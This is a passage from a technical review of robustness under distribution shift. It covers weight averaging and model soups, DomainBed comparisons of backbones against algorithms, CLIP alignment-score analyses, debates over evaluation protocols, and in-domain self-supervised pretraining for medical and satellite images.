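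The gains were smaller for stronger models. The greedy soup averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned copies of a much larger network pretrained on 3 billion JFT images. It scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under shift, against 90.72% and 84.38% for the model with the best validation accuracy. Soups also helped less on ImageNet after pretraining on the larger release of ImageNet than after pretraining on web data. On four text classification tasks, greedy soups of the language models BERT and T5 gained between 0 and 1.4 points over the best single model.

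A single bad model can ruin a uniform soup. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse when they interpolated between the weights of two fine-tuned models, mainly when one had trained at a high learning rate. The greedy procedure leaves such models out because they also score poorly alone. Averaging a pair helped most when fine-tuning had moved the two models away from the pretrained weights in very different directions, which was more likely when the settings varied between runs.

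### Averaging along one training run

Averaging can also combine successive versions of a single model. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged the weights after every training step inside a window. The window opens when validation loss has stopped improving for a set number of steps and closes when the loss has clearly begun to rise. Across five DomainBed data sets, this raised average accuracy on the left-out domain from 63.3% to 66.9%.

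Their explanation is that the average lies in the middle of a flat region of the loss. They proved that the error on a new domain is below the sum of three terms:

- the worst training loss within a fixed distance of the weights, which is low when the region is flat
- half the average difference between the training domains and the new one
- a term that depends on the number of training examples and the size of the region considered

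Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that flatness does not affect the second term, the size of the shift. They also argue that if flatness explained the benefit of averaging, sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat regions directly, should do better than averaging, but it does worse under shift. That objection is weak, because Cha and colleagues found that SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of sharpness-aware minimization. Stronger evidence is that combining the two methods helps on familiar data but not under shift. Chopra and colleagues' flatter CLIP model did not become more robust to natural shifts either.

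*Ensemble of Averages* (2021) studies model parameter averaging, which averages all the weights from an early training step until the end. It has no settings to tune, whereas SWAD has three for each data set. The averaging raised accuracy and made validation accuracy on the training domains a better guide to which model would do best on the new domain. Averaging the outputs of several of these averaged models gained 4 to 6% over standard training.

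### Averaging separate runs, and the four parts of the error

Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, is close to a model soup. It fine-tunes many models from one pretrained network with moderately different settings and averages them uniformly or greedily. Their main contribution is an account of when this should help. For squared error, the expected test error of an average of M models is

bias² + variance / M + covariance · (M − 1) / M + O(Δ²)

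- Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible training runs.
- Variance is how much the prediction for one input changes from run to run.
- Covariance is how far the predictions of two runs err in the same direction.
- Δ is the largest distance between any model's weights and the average. When it is small, the averaged network behaves almost like an output ensemble.

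If the squared bias is 2, the variance 4 and the covariance 1, one model has an expected error of 2 + 4 = 6, and an average of twenty has 2 + 0.2 + 0.95 = 3.15. If the runs were so alike that the covariance was 3, the average of twenty would still have an error of 5.05. Adding models can't bring the error below bias² + covariance, so it helps to make the runs differ, which lowers the covariance. But models that differ too much end up far apart, which increases Δ.

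Ramé and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of wide networks, that variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs, because training constrains the predictions less there. Averaging reduces variance, so it should help with covariate shift. When the relation between input and label changes, the error is mostly bias, which is the same for the average as for its members. They confirmed this on ColoredMNIST, where averaging failed. The color of the digits in this dataset predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. Pretraining similarly did little for the spurious tints in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments.

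Their experiments on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of household and office objects, agree with the account. As the number of models grew to 60, averages of models from separate runs pulled ahead of averages along a single run. The gain was larger when the models made different mistakes, and mixing training objectives increased it further. On the art pictures left out of training, single models with standard training scored 62.9%, the average of many such models scored 67.7%, and an average of models trained with three different objectives scored 69.1%. With extreme training settings, or classifiers that started from different random values, the average could be worse than its members.

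DiWA reached 68.0% on DomainBed, but most of its lead over SWAD came from starting with a linear probe. Without one, it scored 67.1%.

### Output ensembles

An output ensemble runs every member and averages the scores. It works even when the members' weights are far apart, so they need not share a pretrained initialization or even an architecture. Computing time and memory at inference grow in proportion to the number of members. Training takes the same compute for a soup as for an ensemble.

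Weight averaging and output ensembling are close in accuracy. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, output ensembles were slightly more accurate on ImageNet, while under distribution shift the greedy soup tied with the full ensemble and beat the greedy ensemble by 1.3 points. With the larger network pretrained on JFT, the soup and the greedy ensemble were level on ImageNet, and the soup was 0.7 points better under shift. In DiWA, averaging the weights of 20 models gave 67.6% on DomainBed, and ensembling the same models gave 67.2%.

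Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for the difference between the two. For a mixture of two models,

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ α(1 − α)/2 · (−c + s² · v)

where c is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models, v measures how much the models' scores differ across the classes that the soup considers plausible, and s is a scale that calibrates its confidence. A bowl-shaped loss (positive c) favors the soup. Uncertain predictions favor the ensemble, because then v is large. The approximation tracked the measured differences well once they excluded the highest learning rate. It doesn't explain why the advantage should tilt toward soups under shift.

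Ensembles keep one clear advantage over weight averaging, which is better calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ensembling 20 fine-tuned models improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not. Calibration matters when people use a model's confidence to decide when to check its answers.

### What comes from pretraining and what comes from averaging

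WiSE-FT includes the pretrained weights in the average, while model soups, SWAD and DiWA average only fine-tuned models. The two kinds of averaging may therefore be robust for different reasons.

For CLIP's ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT's gain in shifted accuracy over the fine-tuned model splits roughly into two parts. Using the zero-shot model for a random half of the images and the fine-tuned model for the rest would give an expected accuracy of 71.0%, the mean of the two and 2.4 points above the fine-tuned model. WiSE-FT scored 76.9%, so the other 5.9 points of its gain came from combining the models. On ImageNet, the random choice would give 81.4% and WiSE-FT scored 86.8%, so combining the models added a similar 5.4 points.

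Lower variance cannot explain all of the 5.9 points. Ramé and colleagues' formula assumes that the models share a bias because they had the same kind of training. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models learned from different data and have different biases, and averaging them can cancel errors in opposite directions.

Moving averages separate the two effects more directly. Let μ₀ be the pretrained weights, and after each training step t let

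μ_t = β · μ_(t−1) + (1 − β) · θ_t

After T steps of an exponential moving average with decay β, the pretrained weights still have a share of β^T in the average. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, that is about 37%. Wortsman and colleagues showed that this average equals WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, applied to a moving average that leaves out the pretrained weights. In their tests, the moving average without the pretrained weights already improved accuracy on ImageNet and under shift, and mixing the pretrained weights back in could add further robustness.

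On wildlife photographs, keeping the pretrained weights seems to matter more than averaging fine-tuned models. In Singh and colleagues' tests on iWildCam, WiSE-FT improved CLIP's robustness at every training set size, but a greedy soup of nine models did not. Zero-shot CLIP classifies these animals poorly, so its own predictions can't explain the improvement. More likely, mixing in its weights preserved useful features that fine-tuning had distorted.

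Even the reduction in variance from averaging weights depends on pretraining, because starting from the same pretrained model makes separately fine-tuned models safe to average. Ensembling their outputs works without a shared start, but means running every model on each input.

### Learning the average

Plain averaging accepts whatever lies between two models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, instead train further, looking for weights w that low-loss lines connect to both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model. Measuring the loss on the line to the zero-shot model would require CLIP's private training data. They avoid this by assuming that the pretraining loss is at a minimum at the zero-shot weights and curves equally in all directions, which turns it into a squared distance. The full loss is

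L(w) = L_task(w) + λ · ‖w − θ_zero-shot‖² + β · average over a of L_task(θ_fine-tuned + a(w − θ_fine-tuned))

with a between 0 and 1. The second term is the familiar L2-SP penalty, so only the third is new.

On CLIP's ViT-B/16, MERGETUNE scored 82.3% on ImageNet and averaged 62.3% over five shifted sets, compared with 82.5% and 60.6% for Wang and colleagues' version of WiSE-FT. But the 2021 WiSE-FT study reports 82.1% and 62.6% for the same backbone at α = 0.55, and 82.4% and 61.9% at α = 0.6. MERGETUNE lies on the line between those two results, so its lead seems to come from the α that Wang and colleagues used for the comparison. Mixing MERGETUNE's weights with the zero-shot weights gave 82.2% and 62.9%, about half a point above that line. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 had already beaten zero-shot CLIP on every test with this backbone, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as the first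 to do so.

MERGETUNE gave a larger gain with few labels when applied to CoOp, a method that freezes CLIP and learns numerical prompts in place of words. Over 11 data sets, it raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on classes seen in training and on new classes from 71.7% to 77.2%. Most of this gain was also available from an earlier method, KgCoOp, which scored 77.0%. For learned prompts, KgCoOp is the same as MERGETUNE without its third term. Two existing methods for merging models, TIES and DARE, lowered CoOp's score to 66.3% and 70.6%, possibly because the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights were too far apart.

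### Interpolation in language models that reason

Language models can lose variety in fine-tuning much as image models lose robustness. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They then sampled many answers to each test question. If ρ is the chance that one sampled answer is right, the chance that at least one of K is right is

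Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

During fine-tuning, Pass@1 kept rising while Pass@K for larger K soon began to fall, as the models settled on a single line of reasoning for each question. With two questions, a model that always solves the first and never solves the second has a Pass@1 and Pass@4 of 50%. A model that solves each question half the time has the same Pass@1 but a Pass@4 of 94%.

Dang and colleagues averaged the latest weights equally with those from the end of the first pass over the fine-tuning data. This is WiSE-FT with an early fine-tuned model in place of the pretrained one. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late model and a higher Pass@K than the early one. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety, but it made individual answers worse. When a majority vote or a separate scoring model picked the final answer, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better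 than the late model on a set of 500 competition problems. Reinforcement learning that started from averaged weights also reached higher accuracy with less data.

Most of these tests used problems similar to the training problems, so they are evidence more about variety than about distribution shift. Dang and colleagues came closer to testing a shift when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general science, coding and mathematics questions and tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Averaging the model's final weights with those from the third of five training passes again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K. They left open whether the method has other limitations in larger models.

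## Choice of backbone against choice of algorithm in domain generalization benchmarks

Domain generalization benchmarks train a model on several labeled domains and test it on an unseen one. Researchers built these benchmarks to compare algorithms on a fixed backbone, but the benchmarks can also compare backbones under a fixed algorithm. They can therefore directly test the broadest claim about pretraining, that changing the backbone affects accuracy under distribution shift far more than changing the training method. The claim holds easily for older backbones, but with CLIP backbones the choice of fine-tuning method matters about as much as the choice of backbone.

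### The DomainBed protocol

Before 2020, studies of domain generalization used different networks and data splits, and some did not say how they had chosen their settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with eight specialized methods under a single procedure, released as DomainBed. Later work mostly uses five of its seven data sets, leaving out the two made of altered handwritten digits.

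| Data set | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four older photograph collections |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four locations of automatic wildlife cameras |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings |

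For each algorithm and data set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set one domain aside for testing and train on the others, holding back 20% of their images.
2. Fine-tune 20 models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate. On the five data sets above, each starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
3. Select one of the 20 models by a fixed rule and record its accuracy on the test domain.
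4. Repeat with each domain as the test domain and average the results.
5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for selecting a model, which brought the total to 45,900 networks. The usual rule picks the model that does best on held-back images from the training domains. Another leaves out one training domain at a time, trains on the rest, and checks the model on the domain left out. Oracle selection uses images from the test domain, so it shows only how much better selection could get.

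Under the usual model selection rule, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven data sets, and the eight specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Standard training beat the best published results at the time. On OfficeHome, for example, it reached 67.5%, against a previous best of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning explained this, and noted that other methods might gain from the same changes.

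The selection rule mattered more than most of the algorithms. Standard training averaged 63.8% with the leave-one-out rule and 68.9% with the oracle. On ColoredMNIST, whose digits have misleading colors, IRM scored 51.8% under the usual rule, close to chance, but 70.2% with the oracle, compared with 58.5% for standard training. IRM can evidently find a robust solution there, but the training domains give no way to tell which settings produce it. On the five ordinary image data sets, IRM had no clear advantage even with the oracle.

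### Different backbones under standard fine-tuning

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, fixed the algorithm instead. They fine-tuned many pretrained networks in the ordinary way on photographs alone, then tested them on other styles. On OfficeHome, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet averaged 64.1%. ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger convolutional network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, averaged 83.5%. The difference of 19.4 points dwarfs the 3.6 points that separated the best and worst algorithms on OfficeHome in DomainBed. (Kim and colleagues also list 46.1% for the ResNet-50, taken from earlier work, but that average does not fit the three scores beside it, which average 51.7%.)

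Domain adaptation methods train on unlabeled images from the test domain as well as labeled images from other domains. Even with this extra information, the best of them on a ResNet-50 reached 72.8%, 10.7 points below the larger ConvNeXt-XL without any adaptation.

ConvNeXt-XL differs from the ResNet-50 in size, design and pretraining data. Kim and colleagues relied on published models, so they could only partly separate the effects of these differences. Among models pretrained on standard ImageNet, average accuracy over ten tests rose from 45.6% for the ResNet-50 to 52.8% for Swin-S, a transformer with twice as many parameters. Pretraining the same mid-sized ConvNeXt on the full ImageNet collection instead of standard ImageNet added 19.8 points on paintings of 200 bird species. More data of another kind did not always help. ALBEF, which learned largely from captioned images, was the best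 model on DomainNet, at 50.3%, but did much worse on the bird paintings than models trained on labeled images. In *Back-to-Bones*, Angarano, Martini and colleagues (2022) also argued for paying more attention to backbones.

Differences between backbones can hide differences in training recipe. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) applied one method to five backbones on PACS, in a task where the model must also group images from unlabeled classes. The vision transformers scored 90.1% with CLIP pretraining, 87.7% with DINOv2 and 73.3% with DINO. A ResNet-50 scored 55.0% with ImageNet pretraining and 25.4% with CLIP pretraining. Both CLIP networks learned by matching images to captions, so the 65-point gap between them must come mostly from network design and how well the method suits it.

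The choice of optimizer alone can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the same ImageNet-pretrained network averaged 89.0% accuracy on PACS when trained with stochastic gradient descent and 77.7% with Adam. That gap is several times the gap between the algorithms in DomainBed.

Algorithm rankings from an old backbone also fail to carry over to a new one. Kim and colleagues ran five domain adaptation methods on ConvNeXt-XL. CDAN, from 2018, did best on DomainNet with 51.2%, compared with 45.3% for plain fine-tuning. Two newer methods, MDD and MCC, scored 42.8% and 45.6%, although MCC had been ahead on ResNets. Adaptation was still worth doing with a strong backbone, but choosing a method from ResNet-50 results would have led to the wrong one.

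### Different algorithms on one CLIP backbone

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ran the reverse comparison, starting every method from the same modern backbone, a CLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. They used the settings each method's creators recommended. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five data sets. Its last two columns divide the test images by a score explained in the next subsection.

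| Method | All images | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| LP-FT | 66.3 | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| SAGM | 67.3 | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| Zero-shot | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| Attention tuning | 72.7 | 78.4 | 51.8 |
| Model parameter averaging | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| VL2V-SD | 74.9 | 81.6 | 53.7 |
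| MIRO | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The best and worst methods differ by 13 points, so the algorithm clearly matters. Most of the methods with large gains either keep the model close to the pretrained one (MIRO, CLIPood) or average weights along the training run (SWAD, model parameter averaging). VL2V-SD trains the model to match a mixture of CLIP's image and text outputs, and attention tuning trains only the attention layers. CORAL did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning, and SAGM, which optimizes for flat regions of the loss, gained only 1.8 points.

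Standard fine-tuning erased most of CLIP's advantage over a ResNet-50. The fine-tuned model averaged 65.5%, which is 6 points below the zero-shot model and only 1.7 points above the 63.8% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 averaged on the same five data sets with standard training. On Terra Incognita, the CLIP model scored 39.0% and the ResNet-50 47.2%. The two studies chose their settings and test images slightly differently, but that can hardly explain the small gain from a far stronger backbone. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Teterwak and colleagues used one default rate for standard fine-tuning, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned the optimizer and learning rate for each backbone, and Hwang and colleagues found that CLIP models can collapse under settings that suit other networks.

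This helps to explain why studies disagree about whether algorithms matter less on strong backbones. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, compared methods with a linear probe on frozen features, which averages 64.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 75.7% on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. MIRO scored 1.9 points above the probe on the ResNet-50 but 2.0 points below it on CLIP, and most methods gained little over the probe on DINOv2. By contrast, *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a gain over standard training that grew as the pretraining of a ResNet-50 improved. SWAD's gain over standard training was also larger on CLIP (6.7 points) than in its original ResNet-50 tests (3.6 points).

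Both patterns can hold because they are measured against different baselines. Standard fine-tuning loses more robustness when the pretrained backbone has more of it, so a method that limits this loss improves more on fine-tuning when the backbone is strong. A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so the same method improves less on it.

### A method that gains on every backbone

Lyou and colleagues propose a method that doesn't fit this account, because it gains by discarding information instead of preserving it. It trains the image network to place each image near a fixed anchor, the text embedding of "a photo of a [class]". The loss is

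L = L_sem + β₁ · L_align + β₂ · L_comp

- L_sem is the ordinary classification loss, with the anchors as the classifier.
- L_align is the negative cosine similarity between the average embedding of a class in the batch and its anchor.
- L_comp is the negative length of that average embedding. Since each embedding has length 1, their average is long only if they all point in nearly the same direction.

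The embedding therefore loses differences in style, so sketches and photographs of a dog end up close together. The method averaged 75.4% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, 79.5% on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet and 86.3% on the CLIP ViT-B/16. It beat the linear probe by 10 to 12 points on each backbone, and the best earlier result the paper lists for the CLIP backbone was 79.2%. With this method, the ResNet-50 nearly matches a linear probe on CLIP.

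Adding CLIP's image features as a further training target lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with their weight. This is evidence against the view that successful methods must stay close to the pretrained image features. It is weaker evidence against pretraining, because the anchors carry knowledge from another pretrained network. On OfficeHome, the ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with anchors from CLIP's text network, 79.1% with anchors from a pure language model and 76.6% with random anchors. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, accuracy was 58.3% with CLIP's anchors and 36.4% with random ones. Prior knowledge of which classes are alike seems to matter when there are many classes.

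With this method, switching from the ResNet-50 to CLIP added 10.9 points, about as much as replacing a linear probe with the method on either backbone.

### The alignment score

Teterwak and colleagues suspected that good averages conceal failures on images that the backbone never learned well. For an image x with correct class y, their alignment score is

a(x, y) = cos(u, t_y)

where u is the image's embedding and t_y the embedding of "A photo of a {class}" for the correct class. Both come from the CLIP model before any fine-tuning. A high score means that pretraining already placed the image close to the right words.

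They grouped the test images by score and measured the accuracy of the fine-tuned VL2V-SD model in each group. Accuracy was near zero in the lowest-scoring groups and almost perfect in the highest. The other methods showed the same trend.

Similarity to the training data predicted accuracy much less well than the alignment score did. For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues found the most similar image in LAION-400M, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues had done in their study of near copies, and some of the matches were exact duplicates. When they split the test images by this similarity, average accuracy was 76.2% on the more similar images and 69.9% on the less similar ones, a small gap compared with the one from the alignment score. A web image may resemble the test image but have a caption that never names the object, and the alignment score reflects what the model learned from the image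 and caption together.

To build their test, Teterwak and colleagues removed images with very low or very high alignment scores. They checked 100 images per data set in each range of low scores and found many wrong labels, so they dropped everything below 0.15. Images scoring above 0.40 often contained the class name in writing, so they dropped those too. They called the remaining images well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and poorly aligned if they scored below it. They chose 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise steeply at that score. They call the choice somewhat subjective and released the scores so that others can pick another threshold.

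CLIPood did best on the well-aligned images, with 84.7%, while MIRO with parameter averaging did best on the poorly aligned ones, with 57.2%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features learned in pretraining and largely fail to learn new, general ones from the training domains.

### Does the split only select hard images?

The split uses the backbone's own mistakes, so low accuracy on the poorly aligned images is partly guaranteed. Zero-shot CLIP scores 4.5% on the poorly aligned part of Terra Incognita, below the score of about 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Some of these images may be hard for any model.

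The model that also trained on the target domain saw 80% of the images from every domain, so it faced no distribution shift. It still scored only 75.8% on the poorly aligned images, compared with 91.0% on the others, a gap of 15.2 points. CLIPood's gap was 27.6 points, so a gap more than half as large appears even without a shift.

Wrong labels account for some of this difficulty. Among images that scored between 0.15 and 0.20, which remain in the test, 23% had wrong labels in Terra Incognita, 12% in OfficeHome and 11% in DomainNet. The cleaning also removed good images. It discarded 12.4% of VLCS, although at most a third of the images sampled from any discarded score range had wrong labels.

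Many other images contain more than the label mentions. Among photographs labeled "car" in one VLCS domain, for example, the poorly aligned ones often show historical architecture, and the car is presumably small. The score rose with the size of the labeled object on every data set except Terra Incognita. The DINOv2 backbone, which learned without captions and was not used to make the split, also had trouble with the poorly aligned images. With MIRO and parameter averaging, it scored 87.4% on the well-aligned part of OfficeHome and 58.9% on the poorly aligned part.

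The objection does not explain everything. CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones, so missing target data does more harm where alignment is low. But Terra Incognita accounts for most of this difference. On the other four data sets, CLIPood trails by an average of 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones. On the poorly aligned part of OfficeHome, it outperforms the target-trained model, 63.9% to 61.9%.

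The claim that fine-tuning learns little on poorly aligned images also needs qualification. CLIPood beats the zero-shot model by 9.0 points on them and by only 5.7 on the well-aligned ones. The counts for PACS tell the same story:

| PACS images | Zero-shot errors | Corrected by CLIPood | Zero-shot successes | Lost by CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 211 | 70 | 8,410 | 179 |
| Poorly aligned | 160 | 62 | 905 | 15 |

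CLIPood corrected 39% of the zero-shot model's errors on poorly aligned images and 33% on well-aligned ones, where it introduced more errors than it corrected. Accuracy on poorly aligned images is therefore low mainly because the zero-shot model was already less accurate on them, at least on PACS, and fine-tuning improves accuracy more on these images than on others.

The target-trained model is not an upper limit either. It used ordinary fine-tuning, which Teterwak and colleagues' results show is weak for CLIP. Lyou and colleagues' method beats the target-trained model on four of the five data sets without using any target images (75.8% to 70.4% on DomainNet, for example), although it starts from OpenAI's CLIP weights rather than LAION's.

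### Wildlife cameras

Terra Incognita is the one data set on which every method falls far short of the target-trained model. Its pictures are all photographs of animals taken by fixed cameras, often at night, with the animal small or half hidden. CLIP scored 33.2% zero-shot. CLIPood, the best method in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison, reached 58.5%, and the target-trained model reached 92.4%.

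Web data helps less here than with drawings. Blurred pictures of an opossum at the edge of a frame rarely appear on the web with captions, and Udandarao and colleagues' results on rare concepts suggest that a larger web collection would add few of them. The training data for the task cover the animals and the kind of camera, so in principle a method could learn what it needs from the other locations. CLIPood's 25-point gain over the zero-shot model comes from this training data.

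The target-trained score probably exaggerates the remaining gap. A fixed camera takes many nearly identical pictures, so a random split is likely to put almost the same scene in both the training and the test images. This may also explain how the model scored 83.2% on the poorly aligned part, where about a quarter of the sampled labels looked wrong, since whole series of pictures might share the same wrong label. (Some labels may also have been right, with an animal that the checkers missed.)

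The gap also varies. Lyou and colleagues reached 75.1% with CLIP and 59.9% with the ImageNet ResNet-50. With their newer algorithm, the older ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than CLIP did with CLIPood. Of the five data sets, this is the one where the algorithm matters most and where robustness depends least on what the web contains.

### Should the evaluation rules change?

Domain generalization requires an unseen test domain, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that web-scale pretraining data may already include it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls benchmarking domain generalization contradictory, because each evaluation uses the new domain and researchers evaluate many times.

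Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argued that even ImageNet weights leak information about the test domain. They compared linear probing, which relies more on pretraining, with full fine-tuning, which relies more on the training domains. On OfficeHome, linear probing of an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 67.9% accuracy, against 65.5% for fine-tuning. On PACS, it matched fine-tuning when the test domain was photographs but was 31 points less accurate on sketches. In most cases, linear probing did relatively better the closer the test domain was to ImageNet, by a standard measure of distance between image collections. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the test accuracy came from the pretrained weights rather than the training domains.

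They proposed two changes:

- Methods should start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels.
- Each trained model should face several test domains, so that nobody can tune it to one of them.

With self-supervised weights, the probe no longer outperformed fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, scored 43.4% on OfficeHome with the probe and 57.3% with fine-tuning.

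Yu and colleagues then reranked ten algorithms. SWAD came first under both the old and the new rules. Fishr, which seeks invariance across domains, fell from third place to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with a self-supervised transformer. RSC, which works somewhat like dropout, rose from seventh to second with both models. The ranking from random weights agreed better with the ranking under self-supervised pretraining (a rank correlation of about 0.6) than with the ranking under label pretraining (0.26).

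Small random differences could explain some of these changes in rank, because the methods in second to ninth place with the transformer all scored between 71.2% and 72.0%. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither 0.26 nor 0.6 does. SWAD's lead is the firmest result, and it holds under every change of rules.

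Yu and colleagues mention another explanation for the evidence of leakage. Kumar and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can distort good features, so a linear probe on such features can outperform fine-tuning even if the backbone never trained on anything like the test domain. The test with self-supervised weights can't show which explanation is right, because those features were weaker overall. Fine-tuning from them also scored 8 points lower on OfficeHome than fine-tuning from label-trained weights. In addition, self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet still includes photographs like those in the test domain, only without their labels.

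Training from random weights would remove the leak completely, but few of the data sets are large enough for that. When Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with parameter averaging, its accuracy averaged 28.0% over the five data sets, compared with 73.6% for the CLIP transformer with the same algorithm. A ranking of methods at such low accuracy would be of little use for judging the models that people use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already warned that limiting modern techniques reduces the compute that experiments need but makes them less realistic. They also asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons, when collecting a few labeled cartoons would be easier.

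Part of the dispute is about what the benchmark is for. Yu and colleagues accept that anyone who wants the best accuracy on a new domain should start from the strongest weights available. Their rules are meant to measure how well an algorithm transfers knowledge from the training domains to the test domain. Pretraining that already covers the test domain confounds that measurement, but this coverage is the most useful thing about pretraining for someone who has to deploy a model.

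Their proposal to use several test domains has drawn fewer objections, and it serves both purposes. On one group of domains from NICO++, a dataset of photographs with varied backgrounds, choosing settings by test accuracy raised the score by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 points with three.

Others have kept strong backbones and tried to control for the leak. Teterwak and colleagues kept CLIP and reported results separately for the images it had not learned well. Lyou and colleagues repeated their comparison on DINOv2, reasoning that a backbone trained without labels is less likely to have leaked the test labels, and their method still clearly outperformed the linear probe. This is a weak control, since DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, which may well include the styles in the tests.

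The strictest control is to choose the backbone's pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain a CLIP model on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' LAION-Natural, which contains only photographs, and then compare algorithms with drawings as the test domain. Because the model would have seen almost no drawings, any accuracy that an algorithm added on them could hardly come from drawings in the pretraining data. This would require a new pretraining run on 57 million images, and the resulting model would be weaker than the CLIP models in the comparisons above.

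## Pretraining on unlabeled images from the same field: medicine and remote sensing

Web data help less with blurred wildlife pictures than with drawings, and they may help even less with tissue slides, body scans and satellite images. A photograph usually shows one main object, while a tissue slide shows thousands of similar cells, and a diagnosis can depend on the shape of a few of them. A CT or MRI scan is three-dimensional, so a network built for flat pictures can only process it slice by slice. Satellites often record more bands of light than the three in a color photograph. Singh and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did little better than guessing on tumor tissue. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* that features learned from photographs tend to suit medical images poorly because the two kinds of image differ so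 much.

In medicine and remote sensing, expert labels are expensive but unlabeled images are plentiful. Hospitals routinely accumulate slides, and satellites continually photograph the globe. In-domain pretraining trains a network on these unlabeled images before it is fine-tuned on the few labeled ones.

### Learning from images without labels

For contrastive pretraining on squares of lymph-node tissue, the program makes two copies of each square in the batch, crops each copy differently and shifts its colors. The network turns every copy into an embedding z and learns to match the two. For copy i and its partner j, SimCLR's loss is

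ℓ = −ln( exp(cos(z_i, z_j) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(z_i, z_k) / τ) )

where τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With two squares in a batch there are four copies, so each copy has one partner and two rivals. If its similarity is 0.8 with the partner and 0.5 with each rival, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.91 and the loss about 0.1. Training pushes the fraction toward 1. The choice of alterations determines what the network learns to ignore. Hospitals' slides differ mainly in stain color, so random color changes teach it to disregard much of what separates one hospital from another.

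Masked-image pretraining hides most of an image and trains the network to predict the hidden part. For example, a satellite tile of 96 × 96 pixels contains 144 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. If the program hides 108 of them, the network predicts their pixel values in every band from the other 36. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden patches. To keep it low, the network has to learn that roads continue and that fields have an even texture. It also has to reproduce color, which a contrastive network may learn to ignore.

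### New hospitals in Camelyon17

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added a large set of unlabeled images to *WILDS*. For Camelyon17, the researchers pretrained a network on unlabeled patches from the test hospital using SwAV, a contrastive method that assigns images to clusters. They then fine-tuned it on labeled patches from the three training hospitals. Accuracy at the test hospital was 91.4%, compared with 82.0% for standard training with the same data augmentation and 70.8% without it. Pretraining produced a much smaller gain at the training hospitals, where accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.3%.

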